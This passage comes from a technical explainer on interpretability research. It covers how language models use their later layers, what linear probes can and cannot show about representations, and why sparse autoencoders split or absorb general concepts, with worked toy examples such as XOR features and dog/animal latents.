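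$$E(s,\ell) = \frac{\|c_\ell - \bar{c}_\ell\|}{\|c_\ell\|}.$$

The bar marks the value from the run without layer $s$. A result of 0 means layer $\ell$ adds the same vector as before, and 1 means the change is as large as the layer's original contribution. The researchers took the maximum over tokens and prompts so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. They also measured the change in the output probabilities.

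Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after it, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers. Both changed the output by about the same amount. The late layers are therefore important, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

A second version of the test skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. If a late layer had computed a result that the model needed later in the answer, skipping that layer should have affected those tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no such effect, except for a few at the very top.

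Csordás and colleagues think that the late layers mainly refine the probabilities for the next token. To check this, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if processing ended there. From about the middle of the model, these probabilities began to approach the final ones, and the five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final five.

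Around the same depth, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply. Most layers in the first half partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while layers in the second half tended to strengthen it. Superposition makes the directions of these contributions hard to interpret, but the skipping tests don't depend on interpreting them.

The pattern was similar in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion. But in Qwen 3 32B, the early layers depended little on one another, and information from earlier tokens came together only around layer 40, much of it in a single layer. As in the other models, the late layers had little effect on later tokens.

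### Do harder questions use more layers?

If a model solved problems step by step through its layers, a question with more steps should make later layers more important. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score". If $e_\ell$ is the effect of layer $\ell$ on the processing of later tokens, the score is the average layer number weighted by these effects:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

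In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it rises to 3.

The researchers used 20 examples at each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions that require several lookups. The score didn't rise with difficulty or number of steps.

They also tested individual problems by replacing the residual stream with an average at one token and one layer at a time, which erases what is specific to that token. In the Llama models, all the numbers in a chain of arithmetic operations remained important until about the middle layers and then stopped mattering. One would expect the later numbers to remain important until deeper layers, because the model has to combine them with earlier results. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second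 half of the layers again showed no sign of useful computation on the question.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended this work to other models and tasks. Larger models used more layers, but about the same fraction of their total. Qwen 2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed no significant increase in effective depth. Models used largely the same depth for easy and hard tasks.

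Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation on every input. They trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and a linear map can achieve a low average error while missing a rare feature that exists only in the larger model.

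Across 132 models, deeper ones performed better even after controlling for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways depth could improve a model. Layers may build increasingly abstract features, carry out small steps of one smooth process, or act like an ensemble whose errors average out. In the last case, if $L$ layers make independent estimates with the same error variance $\sigma^2$, their average has error variance $\sigma^2/L$, so depth improves the prediction even though no layer builds on another. The paper's title attributes the gains from depth to similar layers, which fits small steps or averaging better than a hierarchy of features.

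### The same pattern in protein models

The refinement in late layers might occur only in models that predict the next word. Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the skipping test on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn from amino acid sequences. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in masked positions or use diffusion. For the models that don't work from left to right, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on masked positions elsewhere.

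In most families, skipping late layers again had little effect on the remaining computation. For ESM2, which fills in masked positions, the pattern was visible at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and stronger in larger versions. In the 15-billion-parameter version, many layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them.

Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations, and compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In large ESM2 models, accuracy improved little over the first half of the layers, was already high in the middle layers, and improved little towards the end, so useful computation seems to be concentrated around the middle.

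Unlike the other models, ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, had almost flat accuracy over the first 60% of layers and improved mainly after that. Its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar to each other in those early layers and diverged afterwards. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form and that the main computation comes later. ProGen3, which uses only some parts of its network to process each token, showed the usual pattern, but the pattern didn't grow stronger with model size.

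The pattern appears under several training objectives, so next-word prediction alone is unlikely to cause it. But ESM3 shows that useful computation doesn't have to be in the first half.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Most of the traced circuits could fit into the first half of a model, with the late layers turning the result into a specific word. The multilingual case supports this division, since the shared concepts are in the middle layers and the last layers are specific to one language. Haiku could identify Texas and find its capital fairly early, then use its late layers to make "Austin" more likely than the alternatives.

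Addition is a partial exception. In Haiku, almost no latent represents the complete sum until the last layers, where the model combines the sum's approximate size with its last digit. This is composition in late layers, but it affects only the next token, so the test on later tokens can't detect it.

The test on later layers could detect the combination of the two paths, but it might register only a small change. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10, and the part that combines the two paths has length 0.5. Removing that part changes the layer's contribution by 5%, which is easy to overlook on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it might determine whether the output is 95 or 92. The effect on the output would be large, as Csordás and colleagues found for late layers, but such an effect could come from either composition or independent refinement.

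The depth score has a similar limitation. A model could use a two-step circuit in its first half for some questions and a one-step circuit at the same depth for others, and the average would barely change. Much of the activity on a prompt is also unrelated to the number of steps. On prompts that ask for addition, for example, many latents represent only that the text is about numbers.

The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally solve problems step by step across layers, using more layers when there are more steps. Csordás and colleagues accept that the circuits of Lindsey and colleagues combine simple operations into more complex ones, but they know of no evidence for a mechanism that sometimes produces the output directly and sometimes feeds another complex mechanism. The calculation (4 + 5) × 3 looks like a counterexample, because the latents for 4 + 5 do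 both. Showing this convincingly would require replacing the intermediate 9 with another number and checking whether the model multiplies that number by 3.

The studies also used different models, so the disagreement may partly reflect differences between Haiku, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. Pythia-70M has so few layers that it can hardly use half of them only for refinement, which may be why its number-sequence circuit extends into the last layer.

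### When the first step finishes too late

A transformer with separate weights at each layer can apply what it has learned only at the layers where it is stored. Suppose a model stores state capitals in layers 10 to 20. If it identifies the state containing Dallas by layer 8, it can then find the capital. But if it doesn't identify a less familiar town's state until layer 22, the layers that could find the capital have already run. The model may then fail the combined question even though it can answer each half separately.

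Earlier studies reviewed by Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for this kind of failure, in which the second step comes too late, at layers that lack the mechanism to carry it out. The remedies proposed in those studies give earlier layers access to information from later ones. Other work in the same review found explicit two-step recall in some cases but not all, which is consistent with the mix of steps and shortcuts in the Dallas graph.

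Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, avoids the problem. Once the model has written "Texas", the word becomes an input token and passes through every layer, starting from the first. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites theoretical work that explains the benefit of chain of thought as extra effective depth. According to the same line of theory, the number of layers is a critical bottleneck for difficult reasoning, which makes the apparent underuse of late layers more surprising.

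Another remedy is to reuse the same layers. In a looped or recurrent-depth model, a mechanism that finds capitals is available on every pass, so if the model identifies a state late in the first pass, it can still find the capital in the second. In a small experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with MoEUT, a design that shares weights between layers. They trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, in some cases without training them to predict the question.

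All of these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained Llama models. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT was 63% accurate with this training and 36% accurate when it also learned to predict the questions. The ordinary transformer was 48% and 41% accurate, respectively.

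Both the architecture and the training objective therefore seem to matter. If the usual objective keeps the depth a model uses fixed, adding loops may not help much, since training would still do little to encourage the model to use them for longer chains of steps. Even after 10,000 fine-tuning steps on arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B used more depth only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. The evidence that MoEUT uses more depth comes from four examples inspected by hand, so it is too early to say whether large looped models would compose more steps.

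## What can a probe miss?

Before attribution graphs, researchers mostly used probes to study what a language model represents at each depth. Probes take little enough compute to train on every layer, and the results often looked like a hierarchy. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight tasks of the kind that older language software handled in separate steps. From earlier to later layers, the answers became readable in roughly the order of those steps: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

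For each task, they trained a series of probes on the frozen model. The first received only the word embeddings, and each later one could draw on one more layer. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in the score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer for the task is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Tenney and colleagues gave the probes access to all earlier layers because a probe on a single layer would miss information that spans several layers or that the network has discarded by that layer.

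The layers where a model appears to perform a task depend on the measure. In the 24-layer BERT-large, performance on many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, but a probe with access to the whole model gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think shallow cues are enough for many easy examples, while harder ones need later layers.

The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place, then give it the semantic role of the thing that got smoked, and finally label it as an organisation, the sports team. This sequence suggests that BERT uses the semantic role to correct the first label, but the probes could give the same results if BERT computed the two independently.

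### Parse trees as distances

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole parse trees in the activations. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance $d_T$ between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one link apart.

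The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps activations to a space in which squared distances match distances in the tree. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \Big|,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at word $w_i$ and $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$. Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own perpendicular direction of length 1. The path from "store" to "was" then consists of four perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is 4. To recover the tree, the researchers connect all the words using the shortest total distance. A second probe, which predicts each word's depth in the tree from the length of its vector, supplies the direction of the links.

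This worked for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model, but not for baselines such as ELMo's word embeddings before they include any context. The baselines' failure shows that the probe can't simply learn to parse by itself, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the tree for anything.

### How much of the order comes from the test sentences?

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend reproduced the results of Tenney and colleagues but challenged the idea of a pipeline. The relevant words are further apart in some tasks than in others, and examples that span more words often need later layers.

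Suppose dependencies become readable at layer 2 for short spans and layer 6 for long ones, while names become readable at layer 3 for short spans and layer 7 for long ones. Dependencies come first at either length. But if 90% of the dependencies in the test set are long and 90% of the names are short, the average layer is 5.6 for dependencies and 3.4 for names, so names seem to come first.

Slobodkin and colleagues found that, in BERT-base, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names within every range of lengths, but a higher one when they compared long dependencies with short names. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

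Another objection is that a probe may learn a property from its training labels instead of finding it in the model. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) gives this as the main reason researchers came to dispute the pipeline after first accepting it. By its account, they have largely stopped trying to assign linguistic tasks to layers, and they rarely tried this on models other than BERT.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) suggests that the order isn't universal. It combined the structural probe with the expected layer to compare the depths at which two kinds of structure appear, the structure inside phrases and the skeleton of the clause, which links the main verb to its direct dependents. The structure inside phrases appeared before the skeleton in BERT, but both appeared at about the same depth in GPT-2. The links in the skeleton probably span more words than those inside phrases, so length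 could explain part of the result for BERT.

The same paper suggests that BERT makes agreement errors when the skeleton forms at the wrong depth. On 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes", BERT-base preferred the correct version in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. The skeleton tended to form too early when BERT-base made an error and too late when BERT-large did. This is weak evidence for an ideal depth, because the models made only 16 and 17 errors and the pattern was opposite in the two models.

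### Why accuracy can rise without new information

It is tempting to read rising accuracy as a sign that the network is gathering information layer by layer. But according to the data-processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information it contains about a label. If $h_\ell$ stands for all activations at layer $\ell$, and each layer depends only on the one before, then

$$I(h_{\ell+1}; Y) \le I(h_\ell; Y).$$

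The activation at a single token can still gain information through attention. If a probe at "it" in the sentence about Mozart's quartet improves at a later layer, its accuracy doesn't show whether attention has just brought in information about the referent or a layer has made information that was already there easier for the probe to read.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits what probes measure. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors available, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve:

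$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with a predictor that doesn't see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, computation can increase this quantity. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a program that only reads English can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. In the same way, a network can make a property linearly readable without gaining any information about the input.

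### The exclusive-or of two features

The smallest example has two features, $a$ and $b$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Layer 1 represents them along separate directions, so linear probes can read both perfectly. Their exclusive-or, $a \oplus b$, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The best linear probe assigns a probability of 50% to every case, so the usable information about the exclusive-or is zero. A linear rule that answers 1 whenever at least one feature is present is still right in 75% of cases, so 75% is the accuracy to beat in experiments of this kind.

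Now let the next layer compute $s = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $t = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$:

| $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | $t$ | $s - 2t$ | $a \oplus b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exclusive-or is now a weighted sum, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly, and the usable information about it has risen from 0 to 1 bit. But the total information about the input has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5, because layer 2 no longer distinguishes the two middle rows.

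The probe's success doesn't show how the network computed the result. Another network could compute the exclusive-or as $\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$, whose terms detect $a$ without $b$ and $b$ without $a$, and a probe would score 100% on both networks. The layer at which the feature appears also depends on the probe. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the exclusive-or from layer 1, before the network has computed it.

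Even a linear probe can combine features that the network hasn't combined yet. Suppose a layer represents "wheel below" and "window above" separately, each as 0 or 1. A linear probe for "car" can add the two and check whether the sum exceeds 1.5. It would then seem to find a car feature in a layer where the network has not yet computed one.

### Combinations the model may never use

An exclusive-or seems a safer test because a linear probe can't compute it from the two features alone. In the 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks tested whether Llama 2 13B represents such combinations even when they seem useless. Marks took 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The probe had to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but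 not both. Linear probes at layer 14 were almost perfectly accurate on statements held out from training.

High dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still detect "Alice" but no longer exceeded 75% accuracy on the exclusive-or. But the effect may not be general. Another researcher replied to the post that probes on a different model reached at most 75% on a similar test, although probes for the two separate features exceeded 90%. According to another reply, accuracy on the small model Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

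One explanation proposed in the replies is that the model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the attention heads that carry them compete. If $v$ and $w$ are the directions for the two features, the activation would be

$$h = a\,v + b\,w + ab\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small vector that appears only when both are present. As long as $\delta$ isn't a mixture of $v$ and $w$, a probe can read $ab$ from it and compute the exclusive-or as $a + b - 2ab$. The model would never have computed it as a step. This would also fit Marks's observation that the exclusive-or accounts for much less of the variation in the activations than either feature does. But the replies also suggest that a model might deliberately compute many combinations early on because some will turn out to be useful, and the probe results can't exclude that.

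Such combinations can also distort a probe for an ordinary feature. If a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on data in which $b$ is always 0, then $a$ and $a \oplus b$ always have the same value, and the probe uses the directions of both. When $b$ is 1, $a \oplus b$ is the opposite of $a$, so its direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. If activations vary equally along the two directions, their contributions cancel and the probe is no better than chance. If they vary half as much along the exclusive-or direction, it contributes a quarter as much to the score, so the probe is still right but by a smaller margin. In Marks's experiments, a probe for true statements worked well when trained on "Alice" and tested on "Bob", but less well when trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones.

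### What the labels leave out

A probe can find only the distinctions in its labels. If the labels are "place" and "organisation", the probe may classify Toronto correctly, but it can't show whether the model also distinguishes sports teams from companies. The structural probe has the same limitation for grammar. *Derivational Probing* notes that because the method relies on distances between words, it can't directly handle theories of grammar that treat phrases as separate units.

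Parent and child concepts cause a further problem because they occur together. If half of the training texts are about dogs and the other half about cars, the labels "dog" and "animal" are identical, and so are the two probes. If the model has one direction for "animal" and a perpendicular one for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, both probes will learn a mixture of the two directions. Adding texts about cats makes the labels differ, but researchers can do this only for the related concepts they think of.

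Probes trained separately on each layer also don't show how a feature passes from one layer to the next. If accuracy is 97% at layers 5 and 6, the feature may have kept the same direction, or layer 6 may have moved it to a new one or recomputed it from other features. Applying the layer-5 probe to layer 6 can show whether the old direction still predicts the feature. If it doesn't, the two probes alone don't show whether layer 6 moved the feature or recomputed it.

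### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

An SAE doesn't need labels, so it could find distinctions that a researcher has not thought of. To compare it with a probe, researchers train one classifier on a few selected latents and another on the whole activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets up such a test with texts labelled by sentiment, topic or emotion, selecting the 1, 20 or 100 latents whose activity is most informative about the label.

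The test includes two controls, 20 randomly chosen active latents and the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most). If the random latents did as well as the selected ones, a high score would not show that the SAE had isolated the concept. If the principal component did as well, the classifier could reach that score without the SAE.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the label than the activation does. But they can make that information easier to use, because the SAE's encoder acts as a hidden layer. If the earlier features $a$ and $b$ lie on perpendicular directions of length 1, separate latents add 2 to the sparsity penalty when both features are present, while a single latent for the pair adds only $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty therefore favors learning one latent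 for $a$ alone, one for $b$ alone and one for both together. A linear classifier can add the first two to get the exclusive-or, even if the network never computes it. So if a linear probe works better on the latents than on the activation, the extra computation may have happened in the SAE.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of features. In its example, three features share two dimensions, and at most two are active at once. The training data combine feature 2 with either feature 1 or feature 3, and the probe must detect whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. The test data combine features 1 and 3.

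Let the three directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. On the training data, the probe can detect feature 1 just by checking whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. But if features 1 and 3 both have the value 0.9, the activation is $(0.36, -0.72)$, and the probe misses feature 1. The activation still contains the information that feature 1 is present, because no other combination of at most two positive features produces it. Recovering that information requires searching for the combination that fits. An ordinary SAE doesn't search, since each latent, like a probe, applies one weighted sum and a threshold.

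### Control tasks, conditional probing and causal removal

A control task tests whether a probe could score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the property from the model. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on parts of speech, it has probably memorized words, and its score is poor evidence about the model. A large gap between the two scores rules out this kind of memorization but doesn't show that the model uses the property. Marks's exclusive-or resembles a control task because its label appears arbitrary, but a linear probe predicted it on new statements.

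Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the word embeddings or an earlier layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the underlying quantity as the information in $Z$ about $Y$ that is usable beyond a variable $W$. It can be written as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W, Z).$$

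In the exclusive-or example, with layer 1 as the baseline, layer 2 adds 1 bit. A layer that only copied $a$ and $b$ would add nothing. A layer that combined "wheel below" and "window above" into "car" would also add nothing, because a linear probe can already combine those features from the baseline. Conditional probing can therefore miss a real step of composition if the probe can perform that step itself. When it finds a gain, it doesn't identify which features produced it.

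Neither method tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If $w$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

Removing one direction may leave the property in others, so amnesic probing repeats the removal until linear probes can no longer detect it. If the model then makes more errors on a task that depends on the property, that is much better evidence that the model uses it than a high probe score is. But removing "animal" may also remove part of "dog", especially if the probe learned a mixture of the two.

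The exclusive-or example also shows how removal can give a misleading negative result. Layer 1 has no direction for $a \oplus b$, so trying to remove one changes nothing, even though the network goes on to compute $a \oplus b$ from that layer. At layer 2, removing the direction can confirm that later layers use $a \oplus b$, but not that the network computed it from $a$ and $b$. To test that, researchers have to change $a$ or $b$ at layer 1 and check whether $a \oplus b$ changes to match at layer 2.

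## Why do ordinary sparse autoencoders break up general concepts?

As in the exclusive-or example, the sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn one latent for two features that occur together. General concepts are especially vulnerable to this, because a child feature such as "dog" never occurs without its parent, "animal".

Feature splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, in which one latent is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Anyone who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine the two.

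To find such splits, they train a probe on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They score each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). For "L", adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while for letters without a split, extra latents added less than 0.01.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent survives and is still active on most of its cases.

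### Why an exception lowers the penalty

Let $p$ be the direction for "animal" and $c$ the direction for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Suppose 70% of inputs show an animal other than a dog, with activation $p$, and 30% show a dog, with activation $p + c$.

An SAE with two latents can represent these inputs perfectly with either one latent for $p$ and one for $c$, or one for $p$ and one along $p + c$. The decoder vectors must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking the activations. The latent along $p + c$ therefore has the decoder vector $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, and its activation on a dog is $\sqrt{2}$.

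| | Latents for $p$ and $c$ | Latents for $p$ and $p+c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on other animals | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on dogs | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average L1 penalty | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Both solutions give equally good reconstructions, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. Its "animal" latent does not activate on 30% of all animals. The encoder can easily produce this exception with the vector $p - c$, which gives 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs.

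Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which absorption happens by degrees. Let $\delta$ be the amount of $p$ that the dog latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. On a dog, the animal latent's activation is then $1 - \delta$, and the dog latent's decoder vector points along $c + \delta p$. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder vectors, so in this example the penalty falls all the way to 1.0. With vectors of length 1, it is

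$$0.7 + 0.3\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right).$$

This falls steadily from 1.30 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.19 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.12 at $\delta = 1$. Training can therefore reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

If every animal in the data is either a dog or a cat, the general animal latent can disappear. One latent for "animal and dog" and one for "animal and cat" cover all cases with a penalty of 1.41 per input. Separate latents for the animal, dog and cat directions would raise the penalty to 2 and add a third latent to the dictionary. This is called feature splitting, and it has the same cause as absorption.

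Trained SAEs behave as the arithmetic predicts, at least in small experiments. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present.

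Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied. With parent and child both at a strength of 1, the parent's latent activated at 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent occurred alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate. Absorption was even weaker when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, but the parent's latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

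Replacing the L1 penalty with a cap on the number of active latents doesn't eliminate absorption. An SAE with such a cap also showed it in a larger toy model, because using fewer active latents for one feature leaves more for others.

### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a general concept whose cases are known, the first letter of a word. Their prompts give a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter Gemma 2 must name. At that word's token, they trained a linear probe for each letter and compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2.

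No SAE's first-letter latents matched the probes' average F1. In the sparsest SAEs, these latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the densest, they missed fewer but were more often active on the wrong words.

One SAE at layer 3 has a latent for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. This latent does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" activates. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

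Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on Gemma's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers took the probe direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. This is much stronger evidence than a silent latent alone, because it shows that Gemma uses the letter information the SAE assigned to "short".

They then counted such cases automatically. They selected tokens on which the probe is right but all the general latents for the letter are inactive, and removed the active latents one at a time. A token counts as absorbed if removing one latent has a clearly larger effect than removing any other, and that latent points at least slightly along the probe direction. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

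The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents, with no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The affected letters varied widely between SAEs. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the general latent is weakly active or several specific latents share the general direction. It also covers only layers 0 to 17, because after that attention has already moved the letter to the position where Gemma gives its answer.

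First letters form an unusually clean hierarchy, since every occurrence of "short" starts with S. Each letter also has very many children, because each common word can have its own latent. The rates may therefore differ for concepts such as "animal", although the argument about the penalty applies to both.

Absorption also affects circuit analysis. If a later feature depends only on whether a word starts with S, an attribution graph for "short" would connect it to the latent for "short", while the graph for "snake" might connect it to the general starts-with-S latent. A researcher comparing the two graphs could conclude that the model uses different mechanisms, when the only difference is in how the SAE divided the activation.

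### Combinations of independent features

Absorption doesn't require a larger dictionary, since the SAE in the dog example has two latents either way. But a larger dictionary allows separate latents for combinations of features that don't imply each other.

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a red triangle then activates two of them, "red" and "triangle". With nine latents, the SAE can have one for each combination, so a red triangle activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although "red triangle" adds no information to "red" and "triangle". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and cites a toy-model study by Anders and colleagues that found such composed latents in trained SAEs.

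The number of latents about a subject is therefore a poor guide to how finely the network divides it. For example, ten colours and ten shapes would need only 20 latents, one for each colour and each shape, but they can form 100 combinations.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues investigated how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They moved latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching, and measured how the reconstruction error changed.

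Adding a latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE usually reduced the error if the latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. Such latents are called novel. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

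Adding latents with a similarity above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented much the same information and the stitched SAE then included it twice. The researchers therefore used these latents to replace the ones they resembled in the smaller SAE, which let them move gradually from one dictionary to the next.

Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. Adding all of these to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two SAEs. Small dictionaries therefore make errors partly because they leave out information, not just because they describe things too coarsely. But more than half of the larger SAE's latents represented information that the smaller one already captured.

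Some of these overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as expected if each combined several features. A latent for "red triangle" would have a similarity of 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle", just above the cutoff. A latent combining three perpendicular features equally would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if it added no new information. The cutoff therefore only roughly separates new information from new combinations.

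To take composed latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" has 2,304 meta-latents and represents each of the 49,152 latents in the original SAE with about four of them. Some of its decompositions are:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with E |
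| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries combine latents from small ones. The entries for E and R also fit the first-letter results, since the latents for "Einstein" and "Rugby" seem to contain the directions for their first letters.

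Given descriptions of the meta-latents that a latent decomposes into and of five candidate latents, GPT-4o-mini chose the correct candidate for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This was a fairly easy test because the four wrong candidates were random. An incomplete description that mentions sport and Ireland could still distinguish rugby from four unrelated subjects.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition doesn't show whether GPT-2 combines "scientist" and "German" to get Einstein or has a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with both. The meta-SAE's units also depend on its dictionary size and sparsity setting, so they are no more certain to be fundamental than the units they replace.

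### Do different training runs agree?

If an SAE recovers the network's own features, retraining it with a different random seed should give nearly the same dictionary. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs learn different features even when only the seed differs.

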